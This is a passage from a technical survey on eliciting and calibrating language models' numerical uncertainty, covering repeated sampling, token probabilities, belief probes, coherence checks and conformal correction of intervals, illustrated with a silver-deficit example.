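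Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, use spread only as a first filter. They ask for each nutritional value repeatedly, take the median, and measure the spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the answers from their median. On 30 ingredients, the medians of repeated answers had a typical error of 31.9% for nutrient ratios. The full procedure, which adds consistency checks and web searches, reduced this to 10.1%. The median absolute deviation identifies unstable answers well, but it does not describe the tails of the distribution because it ignores extreme answers by design.

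*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on uncertainty. The advice is about benchmarks and data labeling, but it also applies to estimates of quantities, because rerunning a prompt doesn't reveal an error that every run shares.

Changing the input between calls can produce more variation. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did this with GPT-4 by basing each prompt on the previous answer. For example, to find a model's prior for how often a coin lands heads, a program could start with some proportion of heads and simulate a few tosses. It would show the model the results, ask for an estimate, and use that estimate to simulate the next tosses. After many rounds, the estimates would follow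 the model's prior distribution.

This works only if each estimate is a random draw from the model's updated belief. A model that always gives its single best estimate breaks that assumption. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines how to tell random draws from best estimates.

### Reading the probability of each number

Repeated sampling estimates probabilities that the model has already calculated for every possible next token. If every possible answer is a single token, a researcher with access to these probabilities can get the whole distribution from one call, with no sampling error.

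For longer numbers, the investigator multiplies the probabilities of the tokens. If each digit is one token, then

P(120) = P(1) × P(2 after "1") × P(0 after "12") × P(stop after "120").

The last factor is necessary because 120 is also the beginning of 1200. The same number can also be spelled in several ways, for example with and without a space in front, and the investigator has to add up their probabilities. Ansari checked this method against 5,000 sampled answers from a small model. The calculation gave the most common number a probability of 57.9%, and that number made up 58.7% of the sample.

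Tokens often don't match digits. GPT-3 splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, so two numbers of similar size can have very different tokens. A model also often fixes a number's order of magnitude only after writing several tokens, as *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* points out.

Writing every number with the same number of digits removes this problem. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) trains models in this format, so that the order of the digit strings matches the order of the numbers. With three digits, a silver deficit of 95 becomes 095. Under the lognormal belief, the first digit is 0 with a probability of 50%, 1 with 45%, and 2 or more with 5%, so the median is 100 and the 95% quantile is 200. If the first digit is 0, there is a 10% chance that the second is 4 or less. The probability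 of a deficit below 50 is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, so 50 is the 5% quantile. A model without this training might give worse estimates in this unusual format.

Hidden reasoning makes the probabilities much harder to use. Ansari found that Qwen3-0.6B began its reply with the marker that opens its reasoning 99.97% of the time, which left almost no probability for a digit. An investigator can wait until the reasoning ends, but by then it may already contain an answer. If it ends with "about 100 million ounces", nearly all the probability will be on 100, while another run might end with 140. The distribution that includes both possibilities is an average over many reasoning texts:

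P(y) ≈ (1/m) × [P(y after reasoning 1) + … + P(y after reasoning m)].

Each text requires its own call, so the method loses its main advantage over sampling.

Token probabilities can also be wrong when the correct ones are easy to calculate. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) used texts that imply exact odds, such as 98 to 99 for red against blue, and found that models' probabilities did not match them. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier findings that, when models simulate opinion surveys, token probabilities concentrate on too few answers and distributions written out by the model do better. Those simulations aim to reproduce disagreement between people, which differs from uncertainty about one quantity.

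### GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities on FermiEval

FermiEval suits this method because its answers are whole-number powers of ten, most of them small enough to fit in one token. Epstein and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reply with only an integer and recorded the 20 most probable first tokens. They rescaled the probabilities of the integers to sum to 100%. Then they collected integers, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeded the nominal level. The interval ran from the lowest collected integer to the highest.

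| Nominal level | Coverage, stated intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated intervals | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage rose by 22 to 30 percentage points, but the interval score at the 90% level got worse. Unless the remaining misses were larger in total, the intervals must have been at least five powers of ten wider on average. The way the researchers built the intervals may partly explain the extra width. If the set contains 12, 13 and a stray 25, the interval runs from 12 to 25, even if the model gives almost no probability to the numbers between 13 and 25.

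The 99% intervals still missed 10% of the answers. The limit of 20 tokens may contribute, since it cuts off the least probable answers. Negative exponents may also cause errors, because the first token may be just a minus sign.

The prompts for the two methods also differed. The one for stated intervals allowed brief reasoning, while the one for token probabilities asked for only an integer, so some of the gain could come from leaving out the reasoning. Epstein and colleagues could test the token-probability method on only one model, because the companies behind the other two commercial models did not provide enough token probabilities.

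### Priors for correlations

In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) applied the method to numbers with several tokens. They asked GPT-4o to predict the correlation between two variables, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the variables move together. A program listed the likely sequences of tokens, multiplied the probabilities in each, and combined the results for different spellings of the same number, such as "0.65" and ".65".

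The result is a set of spikes at separate values, so the researchers replaced each spike with a small normal curve and added up the curves. They chose a standard deviation of 0.4 for these curves by testing on 300 pairs of variables with known correlations. The table shows the results for 2,096 other pairs.

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o states a mean and standard deviation | 49.1% |
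| Token probabilities, smoothed by a standard rule | 59.9% |
| Token probabilities, smoothed by the tuned amount | 89.2% |

Switching from stated numbers to token probabilities raised coverage by about 11 points, and tuning the smoothing added another 29. Much of the interval's width comes from the tuned smoothing curves. Even if GPT-4o had put all its probability on 0.3, the 95% interval would run from about −0.49 to 0.91, which is 70% of the possible range. Most of the method's good coverage is therefore due to the 300 known answers. The token probabilities still help put the interval in the right place, since the method's average error was 0.26, compared with 0.51 for a prior that treats all correlations as equally likely.

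The stated standard deviations were poor for a different reason. GPT-4o gave 0.1 for 74% of the pairs. It also gave 0.1 for 46 of 50 pairs whose names were random strings, which carried no information about the correlation. In a sample of 100 observations, the correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of 1/√99, or about 0.1. Gong and Castro Fernandez think that the model was giving this sampling error instead of its own uncertainty. If so, a clearer prompt might have reduced the advantage of token probabilities.

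No published experiment seems to compare sampled with stated quantiles of numerical quantities on current models.

### The truncated-belief theory

Epstein and colleagues offer a theory of why stated intervals are too narrow, which also suggests how to combine repeated intervals. They suppose that a model has a complete probability distribution for the quantity but uses only a slice of it in each call. The slice contains a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies at random between calls. The model calculates its interval as if the slice were the whole distribution.

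Let F(x) be the probability that the complete belief gives to values at or below x, and let the slice start at probability I. All starting points between 0 and 1 − β are equally likely. For a nominal level of 1 − α, the bounds L and U satisfy

F(L) = I + βα/2,

F(U) = I + β(1 − α/2).

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

F(U) − F(L) = β(1 − α).

The result no longer depends on the starting point, so every interval contains the same share of the complete belief. If that belief is calibrated, the coverage equals this share. Epstein and colleagues suggest estimating β from the level at which coverage stops rising. With β = 0.65, the theory predicts the following:

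| Nominal level | Predicted coverage | GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The fit is good, given a standard error of about two points. But it is weak evidence for the theory, because a model that gave the same interval at every nominal level would fit about equally well.

For the lognormal belief about silver, the theory implies that a model asked repeatedly for a 90% interval would give answers like these.

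| Slice of the belief | Reported 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Lowest 65% | 46 to 113 |
| Middle 65% | 71 to 141 |
| Highest 65% | 88 to 218 |

### Pooling repeated intervals

Taking the medians of the lower and upper bounds from many calls would give 71 to 141, which is as overconfident as a single answer. Epstein and colleagues show that taking the α/2 quantile of the lower bounds and the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper bounds recovers the correct interval.

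The proof is short. Because the slice's starting point is uniformly distributed, F(L) is uniformly distributed between βα/2 and 1 − β + βα/2. The α/2 quantile of a uniform distribution lies a share α/2 of the way along it, at

βα/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2.

The β terms cancel, so the investigator doesn't need to know how much of its belief the model uses. In the silver example, F(L) lies between 0.0325 and 0.3825. The point 5% of the way through that range is 0.0325 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.05, which corresponds to a deficit of 50. The same calculation for the upper bounds gives 200.

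Estimating extreme quantiles again takes many calls. With 20 calls for a 99% interval, the lowest lower bound would typically be near 42, the 2% quantile of the silver belief, instead of 34, the 0.5% quantile.

The result also depends on strong assumptions. The slices have to be equally likely to fall anywhere in the model's belief, because if the model always used the middle 65%, every call would return 71 to 141 and pooling would change nothing. The model also has to calculate each slice's quantiles correctly, and its complete belief has to stay the same from call to call. Even then, pooling recovers only the tails of the model's belief. If the belief is centered on 100 with little probability above 200, and the truth is 400, the pooled interval will miss too.

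Epstein and colleagues did not test pooling. In the closest test, *CHAIN* (2026) averaged five independent forecasts from DeepSeek-V3 on eight datasets and found only small improvements in calibration and accuracy. But the forecasts were probabilities of events, and the theory recommends a different form of pooling from averaging.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues found a pattern that partly resembles the theory. They asked Llama 3.3 70B for the probabilities that a traveler from Indianapolis would choose each of 300 airports. One answer gave probability to 19 destinations, while 20 answers together included 32. The most probable destinations settled quickly, and most of the remaining variation was among unlikely ones, so a single answer can leave out unlikely outcomes that the model includes at other times. But airports have no numerical order, so the result can't show whether a model uses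 a continuous slice of its belief about a quantity.

Results from newer models suggest that β would have to vary a great deal. Hobor and colleagues' coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals implies a β of about 0.45, while the same model's 90% intervals in Qin and Andriushchenko's tests imply 0.72 to 0.81. The theory allows β to differ between questions, so these results don't refute it, and coverage at a single level can't test it. Coverage at several levels is more informative because the theory predicts a gap of (1 − α)(1 − β) between nominal and actual coverage, which grows with the nominal level, as Qin and Andriushchenko found.

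Repeating the same question would be a stronger test of the theory. Claude Haiku 4.5's coverage of 9.5% implies a β of 0.1. If the theory is right, Haiku's intervals for one question should be scattered across its whole belief distribution, and two of them should overlap only about 20% of the time. If they nearly always overlap, the low coverage must have another cause, such as a belief distribution that is too narrow or in the wrong place, and pooling will not correct it.

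## Whether the reported distribution matches the model's own belief

The truncated-belief theory assumes that a model has a complete belief about the silver deficit and that each answer reveals part of it. Any test of faithfulness makes a similar assumption. On FermiEval, GPT-4o-mini's written intervals had much lower coverage than the intervals built from its token probabilities. The two sets of intervals cannot both match a single belief, and an investigator needs some idea of what that belief is before finding out which set matches it.

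### What could count as a model's belief

The simplest candidate for the model's own belief is the distribution of its answers over repeated calls. Each prompt and temperature gives exactly one such distribution, which anyone can measure with enough calls. But it describes what the model writes, which can differ from how likely the model takes something to be. A racing fan who gives the favorite a 55% chance will name the favorite every time someone asks her who will win, so her answers have no spread even though she is very unsure.

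Another candidate for the model's own belief is an internal state that a probe can read from its activations. This state exists before the model answers, so the format of the answer can't distort it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the activations predicted the model's reliability better than its stated confidence did. But a probe trained on correct answers may pick up information that the model never uses.

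Interpretationist philosophers think that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and holds that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take a similar approach to testing models. Their approach needs no access to the model's internals, and it connects beliefs to decisions, since the model's probabilities should affect which bets it accepts. It fails if the model's answers and decisions are inconsistent, because then no single belief predicts them.

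A skeptic can reject all of these and hold that the model has no belief about the deficit until someone asks, and that the question helps create one. Some researchers take a similar view of people. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites economics reviews which stress that nobody can observe a belief directly and that asking for it may shape it. Asking can also change what people do next, but with models a researcher can avoid this effect by asking for the belief and the decision in separate conversations.

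### Reading quantiles from hidden states

Julianna Piskorz and colleagues tested whether a model's activations contain the distribution of its answers before it writes any digits. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, they gave Llama-2-7B, a small, older model, a series of numbers as text and sampled its prediction of the next number 100 times. They then trained a probe to predict the quantiles of those 100 answers from the activations at the end of the input. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model and no sampling.

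The numbers ranged from thousandths to thousands, and in ordinary training the errors on the largest ones would have dominated. The researchers therefore split the task in two. One part of the probe predicts the order of magnitude and the other predicts the value relative to it, so for a median of 140 the parts should give "hundreds" and 1.4. The probe learns each quantile by minimizing the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a predicted quantile q and a sampled answer y,

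loss = τ(y − q) if y is above q,

loss = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

At the 95% level, the loss is 0.95 for an answer one unit above q and 0.05 for an answer one unit below. As with the interval score, the average loss is lowest when q is the 95% quantile.

On synthetic series, mostly noisy waves, the probe's 50% intervals contained 48% to 53% of the model's answers, and its 90% intervals contained about 91%. Real series, such as births and airline passengers, were harder for the probe, especially if it had not seen similar data.

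| Data used to train the probe | Share of the model's answers inside 90% intervals, real series |
|---|---|
| Real series from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| Real series from other datasets | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series only | 67.7% |

These results show that the activations encode how widely the model's answers will spread, but not that the spread is the right size. The researchers checked only single-number predictions against the true next values, and the probe's predictions were about as accurate as those from the sampled answers. They did not ask the model for a range, so the results don't show whether it could have stated the spread encoded in its activations.

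The experiment can't show whether answers or activations are the better guide to belief, because the probe was trained on the answers. The sampling also discarded the least likely candidates for each token, up to 5% of the probability, which trimmed the tails slightly. Given the 67.7% figure, when a stated interval disagrees with a probe on unfamiliar data, the probe may be wrong rather than the interval.

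### Inferring a belief from answers and decisions

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 separate questions about each case, three about how likely an event was and 13 about a decision, such as whether to test the patient. For 12 of the decisions, the prompt implied a probability above which the model should act. For example, a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the probability is above one third. The other thresholds were 20%, 10% and 5%.

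Under the lognormal belief about silver, the chance of a deficit above 150 is about 17%. Someone who holds this belief should act at thresholds of 5% and 10% but not at 20% or 33%. Her decisions alone would show that her probability is between 10% and 20%.

The researchers assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. In their model, stated probabilities scatter around z, and the chance of acting rises with it:

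logit P(act) = a + b × logit(z), with b > 0.

Here logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)), and a and b differ between questions. The researchers estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

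For the best models, the probability stated in answer to a single direct question gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is good evidence that these models' stated probabilities reflect something their decisions also depend on. Weaker models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions less well, and those decisions depended more on wording. When the prompt described the decision as a bet, weaker models often acted only at a higher probability.

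Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. If a stated probability included all the information a model has about a patient's diagnosis, also knowing the model's decision would not help predict who is ill. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, a statistical test found that the decision contained extra information, though often only a small amount. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and some of the smaller figures could be due to chance.

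Decisions are imperfect evidence too, because a model may not apply the rule in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that open models' decisions to answer or abstain barely followed the stated threshold, even when the prompt gave the probability of being correct. As the threshold rose by 40 percentage points, the level at which OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 switched between abstaining and answering rose by only 7 to 31 points. A researcher who inferred beliefs from these decisions could mistake a failure to apply the rule for an odd belief.

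These studies all concern yes-or-no events, for which a single probability can express the whole belief, but a belief about a quantity requires a full distribution. A researcher could extend Smolin and Wilder's method by assuming that the same μ and σ underlie everything a model writes about the silver deficit, estimating them from its stated quantiles, and checking whether they predict its decisions.

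### How much the question creates

Some of Smolin and Wilder's results support the skeptic. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times without giving a number, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so the model's belief depends partly on the conversation.

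Epstein and colleagues suggest that if a model's distribution changes from call to call, the average over calls should count as its subjective probability. For silver, suppose each run's 90% interval goes from half its median to double its median, and the medians vary just as widely around 100. The averaged distribution then has a 90% interval of about 38 to 266. An interval of 50 to 200 from a single run matches that run's reasoning but is too narrow for the model as a whole.

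Still, part of what a model reports comes from the model itself. Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's answers to some extent from those it gave after different reasoning, which would not be possible if each question created a belief from nothing. Huang and colleagues found that Llama models of different sizes disagreed more about travelers' destinations than a single model did when the prompt changed. On a standard measure, the distance between distributions was 0.36 to 0.50 between models and 0.13 to 0.33 between prompts. The model's contribution is less clear in the tails, where Huang and colleagues' distributions varied most between repeated answers.

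### Tests with a known distribution

Researchers can check which protocol recovers the right probabilities when they already know what those are. Charles Lovering and colleagues at the AI company Kensho did this in 2024 with simple stories, such as one about a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. According to *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), GPT-4o put 99.7% of its next-word probability on "red". The researchers measured error as the amount of probability that would have to move to match the correct odds. Six models had average errors of 0.40 to 0.50, worse than the 0.27 from assigning probabilities at random. GPT-4o-mini's choice between white and purple depended heavily on which color the story mentioned first.

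Lovering later repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. He had to switch off their reasoning because OpenAI doesn't provide token probabilities otherwise. The probabilities still didn't follow the odds, and GPT-5.2 always chose the color with more marbles.

GPT-5.2 may have judged the odds well and still always named the likelier color, since that gives the best chance of guessing right. Token probabilities can therefore fail to express a model's belief even when the model uses the numbers in the prompt sensibly. This explanation fits GPT-4.1-mini less well, because it almost always picked whichever color came first.

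Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used census data to ask 17 models whether an American with certain characteristics earned more than $50,000. They either read the token probabilities of two multiple-choice answers or asked for a probability as a number. The token-based estimates clustered around 50% before instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Afterwards, many were close to 0% or 100%, even when the characteristics revealed little about income.

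Asking for a number improved calibration for most of the tuned models. The average gap between estimated and actual frequencies fell from 24 percentage points to 5 for GPT-4o-mini and from 21 to 11 for Mixtral 8x22B. But the token probabilities were usually slightly better at ranking people by income, so they contained some information that was missing from the stated numbers.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested how well models could reproduce the survey answers of groups such as Democrats or Republicans. The model either stated the percentages, wrote a sequence of 30 simulated answers, or chose one answer while the researchers read the model's token probabilities. The table shows GPT-4's average distance from the real distribution, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

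| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Token probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.363 |
| Token probabilities, unadjusted | 0.550 |

GPT-4's raw token probabilities were worse than giving every option equal probability. Adjusting the temperature removed most of the difference, so the main fault was that GPT-4 put too much probability on one answer. The sequences were at a disadvantage, because even 30 draws from the correct distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a distribution better than they can sample from it. When they told a model how often a biased coin lands heads, its token probabilities again didn't match that figure, but its stated percentages and sequences of flips came much closer.

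The census and survey experiments used models that are now old, and later researchers have mostly relied on the results instead of repeating the experiments. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, for example, used stated percentages for GPT-5 because Meister and colleagues had found that this method worked best.

One newer result instead favors token probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compared two ways of classifying 200 professional texts into four categories, one of which was "insufficient information". Probabilities calculated from how likely the model was to continue with various phrases gave the right category seven percentage points more often than probabilities the model printed, and had better proper scores. The probabilities of whole phrases may reveal more than those of multiple-choice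 letters, so the advantage of stated numbers could depend on how a researcher reads the token probabilities. It is still unclear which method works better for quantities, because Renda and colleagues compared only different forms of stated distribution.

### Coherence checks without a right answer

Nobody knows the right distribution for next year's silver deficit, but an investigator can still check whether a model's answers agree with each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did this with stock returns. They divided the next day's return into four bins and asked 15 models for the probability of each bin and each combination of bins, with a separate conversation for each of the 14 events. In one example, two neighboring bins received 40% and 38.33%, but the two together received 81.67% instead of 78.33%. A gambler could exploit this mismatch with a set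 of bets that profits whatever happens, which economists call a Dutch book.

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit that the gambler can guarantee per dollar staked. If p₁ to p₁₄ are the model's probabilities and q₁ to q₁₄ are any consistent set, this profit equals

the smallest possible value of max |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

In the example, the incoherence is 1.11 percentage points, because raising each of the first two probabilities and lowering the third by that amount makes them agree. Average incoherence ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. A forecaster can be perfectly coherent but inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

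GPT-OSS-120B became much less coherent when the prompt included an irrelevant remark, such as a stranger's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. When it gave all 14 probabilities in one answer, its incoherence nearly disappeared. Seeing every event at once may have helped the model express a belief it already had, or the model may have generated a consistent set of numbers on the spot. Agreement between separate conversations is therefore better evidence of a belief than agreement within one answer.

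For quantiles, the investigator can directly compare the numbers from median-first and tails-first prompts. Repeating each prompt shows how much of the difference is due to chance. If the 95% quantile typically differs by 10% between repeats of one order but by 40% between the two orders, the order affects the reported tail. It could do so even if both orders had the same coverage.

A model's answers to fixed-value and fixed-probability questions should also agree. Suppose a model is asked for the value that the deficit has a 5% chance of exceeding, and it answers 200. If it is asked in a new conversation for the chance that the deficit exceeds 200, it should answer 5%. If it answers 15% instead, a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 would have a 95% quantile of about 300, not 200. The two answers can't both reflect the same belief, although the check doesn't show which is wrong.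 People failed a version of this check in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 24 quantities.

The 200 in the second question could act as an anchor, as "8 million" did in O'Hagan's census question. A more careful check would ask about 150, 200 and 300 in three separate conversations. For the lognormal belief, the answers should be about 17%, 5% and 0.5%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) does a similar check with words, testing whether models translate terms such as "improbable" into numbers and back consistently. No published experiment seems to have checked models' quantiles this way.

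Yamin and colleagues checked whether a model's overall probability for an event matches the one implied by its conditional probabilities. For example, if a model puts the chance of a recession at 30%, and the chance of a silver deficit above 150 at 5% with a recession and 22% without one, its overall probability of that deficit should be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 22%, or about 17%. On the medical tasks, models' answers typically broke this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. The models whose stated probabilities best matched their decisions did not necessarily do well on this test, so a model can act on the probabilities it states even if they are inconsistent with each other.

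## Correcting intervals after they are reported

An investigator who knows that a model's intervals are too narrow can widen them without questioning the model again. Conformal recalibration measures how far the intervals missed on questions with known answers and uses those misses to adjust new intervals. It works with any protocol because it requires only the intervals and the true values.

### Nineteen questions with known answers

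The standard method for intervals comes from *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, by Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019). Suppose an investigator wants 90% intervals for quantities like the silver deficit, all in million ounces. The steps are:

1. Collect 19 similar questions with known answers, and ask the model for a 90% interval on each, using the same prompt as for the new questions.
2. For each interval from L to U, measure how far the true value y falls outside it: distance = max(L − y, y − U). If the interval is 60 to 90 and the truth is 125, the distance is 35. A true value inside the interval has a negative distance, such as −10 for an interval of 80 to 120 and a truth of 110.
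3. Sort the distances and take the one with rank 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18.
4. Subtract that distance from the lower bound of every new interval and add it to the upper bound.

The sorted distances might be −30, −25, −22, −18, −15, −12, −10, −8, −6, −5, −3, −1, 2, 5, 9, 14, 20, 35 and 80. Twelve of the 19 intervals (63%) contained the truth. The 18th smallest distance is 35, so a new interval of 80 to 120 becomes 45 to 155. A negative 18th distance would have narrowed the interval.

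The method works because the distance for a new question of the same kind is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 distances. The corrected interval contains the truth if the new distance is no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 old ones, which has a chance of 18 in 20, or 90%. Although 90% of 19 is about 17, using the 17th smallest would give only 85%.

For n questions and a nominal level of 1 − α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the rank exceeds n, the correction is infinite, so the method needs at least 9 questions for 90% intervals, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

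The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 questions that the investigator might have collected. With a single set, the coverage of the corrected intervals typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points and has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 500 questions, the typical difference is only 1.3 points.

### Fixed and scaled corrections

Adding 35 to each bound makes sense only if all the quantities are similar in size. The table shows three kinds of correction applied to intervals on different scales.

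| Correction | Silver deficit, million ounces: 80 to 120 | National budget, billion dollars: 800 to 1,200 | Unemployment rate, percent: 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 35 on each side | 45 to 155 | 765 to 1,235 | −31 to 40 |
| Add half the width on each side | 60 to 140 | 600 to 1,400 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| Divide and multiply the bounds by 1.5 | 53 to 180 | 533 to 1,800 | 2.7 to 7.5 |

The fixed correction barely changes the budget interval and makes the unemployment interval useless. To scale the correction, the investigator divides each distance in step 2 by the width of its interval, then multiplies the chosen value by the width of each new interval. The last row of the table shows a fixed correction on a log scale. FermiEval's answers are already exponents, so adding 2 to an upper bound multiplies the quantity it represents by 100.

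Scaling the correction makes intervals slightly wider when all the quantities are on one scale. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) tested the fixed correction and two scaled ones on 12 datasets, such as house prices in one county. All three had coverage near 90%, and the fixed correction gave the narrowest intervals every time, usually by a few percent. But each dataset had only one kind of outcome, so the result doesn't apply to a benchmark that mixes quantities on different scales.

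One of the scaled corrections divided each miss by the distance between the median and the nearer bound. It sometimes produced enormous intervals because that distance can be close to zero. Dividing by the interval's full width is safer. For example, if a model gives a median of 100 and an upper bound of 101, and the true value is 130, the miss is 29 times the distance between the median and the bound.

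### Results for language models

Epstein and colleagues used FermiEval's 500 training questions to correct the models' intervals, then tested the correction on the other 500. Coverage came close to the nominal level for every model. The table shows interval scores averaged over the three main models.

| Nominal level | Score before correction | Score after correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
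| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

For GPT-4o-mini alone, the score at 99% fell by 54%, from 238 to 109. Its corrected intervals also scored better at every confidence level than the ones built from its token probabilities. Both methods used the training questions, but the token-probability method used them only to choose a temperature, which doesn't guarantee any level of coverage. Epstein and colleagues did not report results for token-probability intervals with the conformal correction.

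A score of 109 is still poor. If 1% of the answers fell outside the corrected intervals by an average of 20 powers of ten, those misses would contribute 40 points to the score, leaving an average interval width of 69 powers of ten. At 99%, the correction equals the fifth-largest of the 500 distances, so a few very large errors can widen every interval.

Hobor and colleagues needed a scaled correction because their quantities ranged from proportions to values in the thousands. Coverage of the 95% intervals rose from between 9% and 44% to near 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and data source. They divided the distance between the truth and the model's best estimate by the width of the interval, took the required quantile q of these ratios, and built new intervals as

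estimate ± q × (original width).

The values of q were typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues describe this as widening the intervals two to five times, but the formula adds q full widths on each side of the estimate, so the new intervals are 4 to 10 times as wide. With q = 2, a range of 80 to 120 around an estimate of 100 becomes 20 to 180. The formula also discards any skew in the model's answer. With the same q and estimate, a range of 50 to 200 becomes −200 to 400, which includes impossible values if the quantity can't be negative. Working with logarithms would avoid this.

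The calibration sets were small. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the valid answers for calibration, which gave at most 30 from each source's 100 questions. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% interval uses the one ranked 30th, so the single worst answer sets the width for the whole group. They flagged groups with fewer than 15 calibration questions as insufficient, but a 95% guarantee needs at least 19. DeepSeek-Reasoner gave so few valid answers at low effort that it had only about three calibration questions per source.

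### Choosing a protocol when correction is possible

An investigator who has enough questions with known answers can correct any protocol's intervals to have the right average coverage. The protocol's raw coverage then matters much less than how wide the corrected intervals are and whether the hard questions get the wide ones.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model's errors are normally distributed on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for easy questions and 0.5 for hard ones. One protocol produces intervals of the same relative width for every question. Another produces intervals that are five times as wide on the log scale for hard questions as for easy ones. After correction to 90% coverage overall, their intervals around an estimate of 100 are as follows.

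| Protocol | Easy questions | Coverage | Hard questions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for all | 53 to 190 | 100% | 53 to 190 | 80% |
| Width follows difficulty | 85 to 118 | 90% | 44 to 228 | 90% |

The second protocol's intervals are about a fifth narrower on average and have the right coverage for both kinds of question. This would be true even if its original intervals had all been far too narrow.

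The same reasoning applies to self-anchoring. If writing the median first makes a model place its bounds only 60% as far from the median as they should be on a log scale, and does so on every question, a correction that rescales the log width removes the effect by turning 66 to 152 back into 50 to 200. If writing the median first narrows the range mainly on hard questions, the correction will leave those ranges too narrow and make the easy ones too wide. An experimenter could test this without extra model calls by using half of the questions to correct each order's intervals and comparing interval scores on the other half.

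In ordinary statistical models, the form of the original prediction can affect how wide the intervals are after correction. Romano and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network on 11 datasets: networks that predicted a single value, with the same margin around every prediction, and networks that predicted a lower and an upper quantile. After correction, both had coverage of about 90%, but the quantile networks' intervals were 35% narrower. According to *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025), the more accurate the original quantiles are, the closer coverage comes to the nominal level for each kind of question, not only on average.

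If intervals will be corrected afterwards, the prompt can also ask for a level other than the target. Sesia and Candès got narrower 90% intervals when they tuned the original intervals to cover about 80% and then used the correction to raise coverage to 90%. An investigator could ask a model for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, correct each set to 90% coverage, and keep the requested level that gives the best interval score on a separate set of questions.

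### When the new question is different

Average coverage can hide large differences between groups. In *QuantSightBench*, coverage was much lower for very large quantities, so a single correction that raised the average to 90% would probably leave coverage too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in generated text about inventions and landmarks. A standard correction based on both categories together reached the target on average but not within each category.

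*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) examines two remedies: scaling the correction to the expected error, and calculating a separate correction for each group. Separate corrections require enough questions with known answers in every group. The investigator must also be able to assign a new question to a group before knowing its answer, for example by the size of the model's median.

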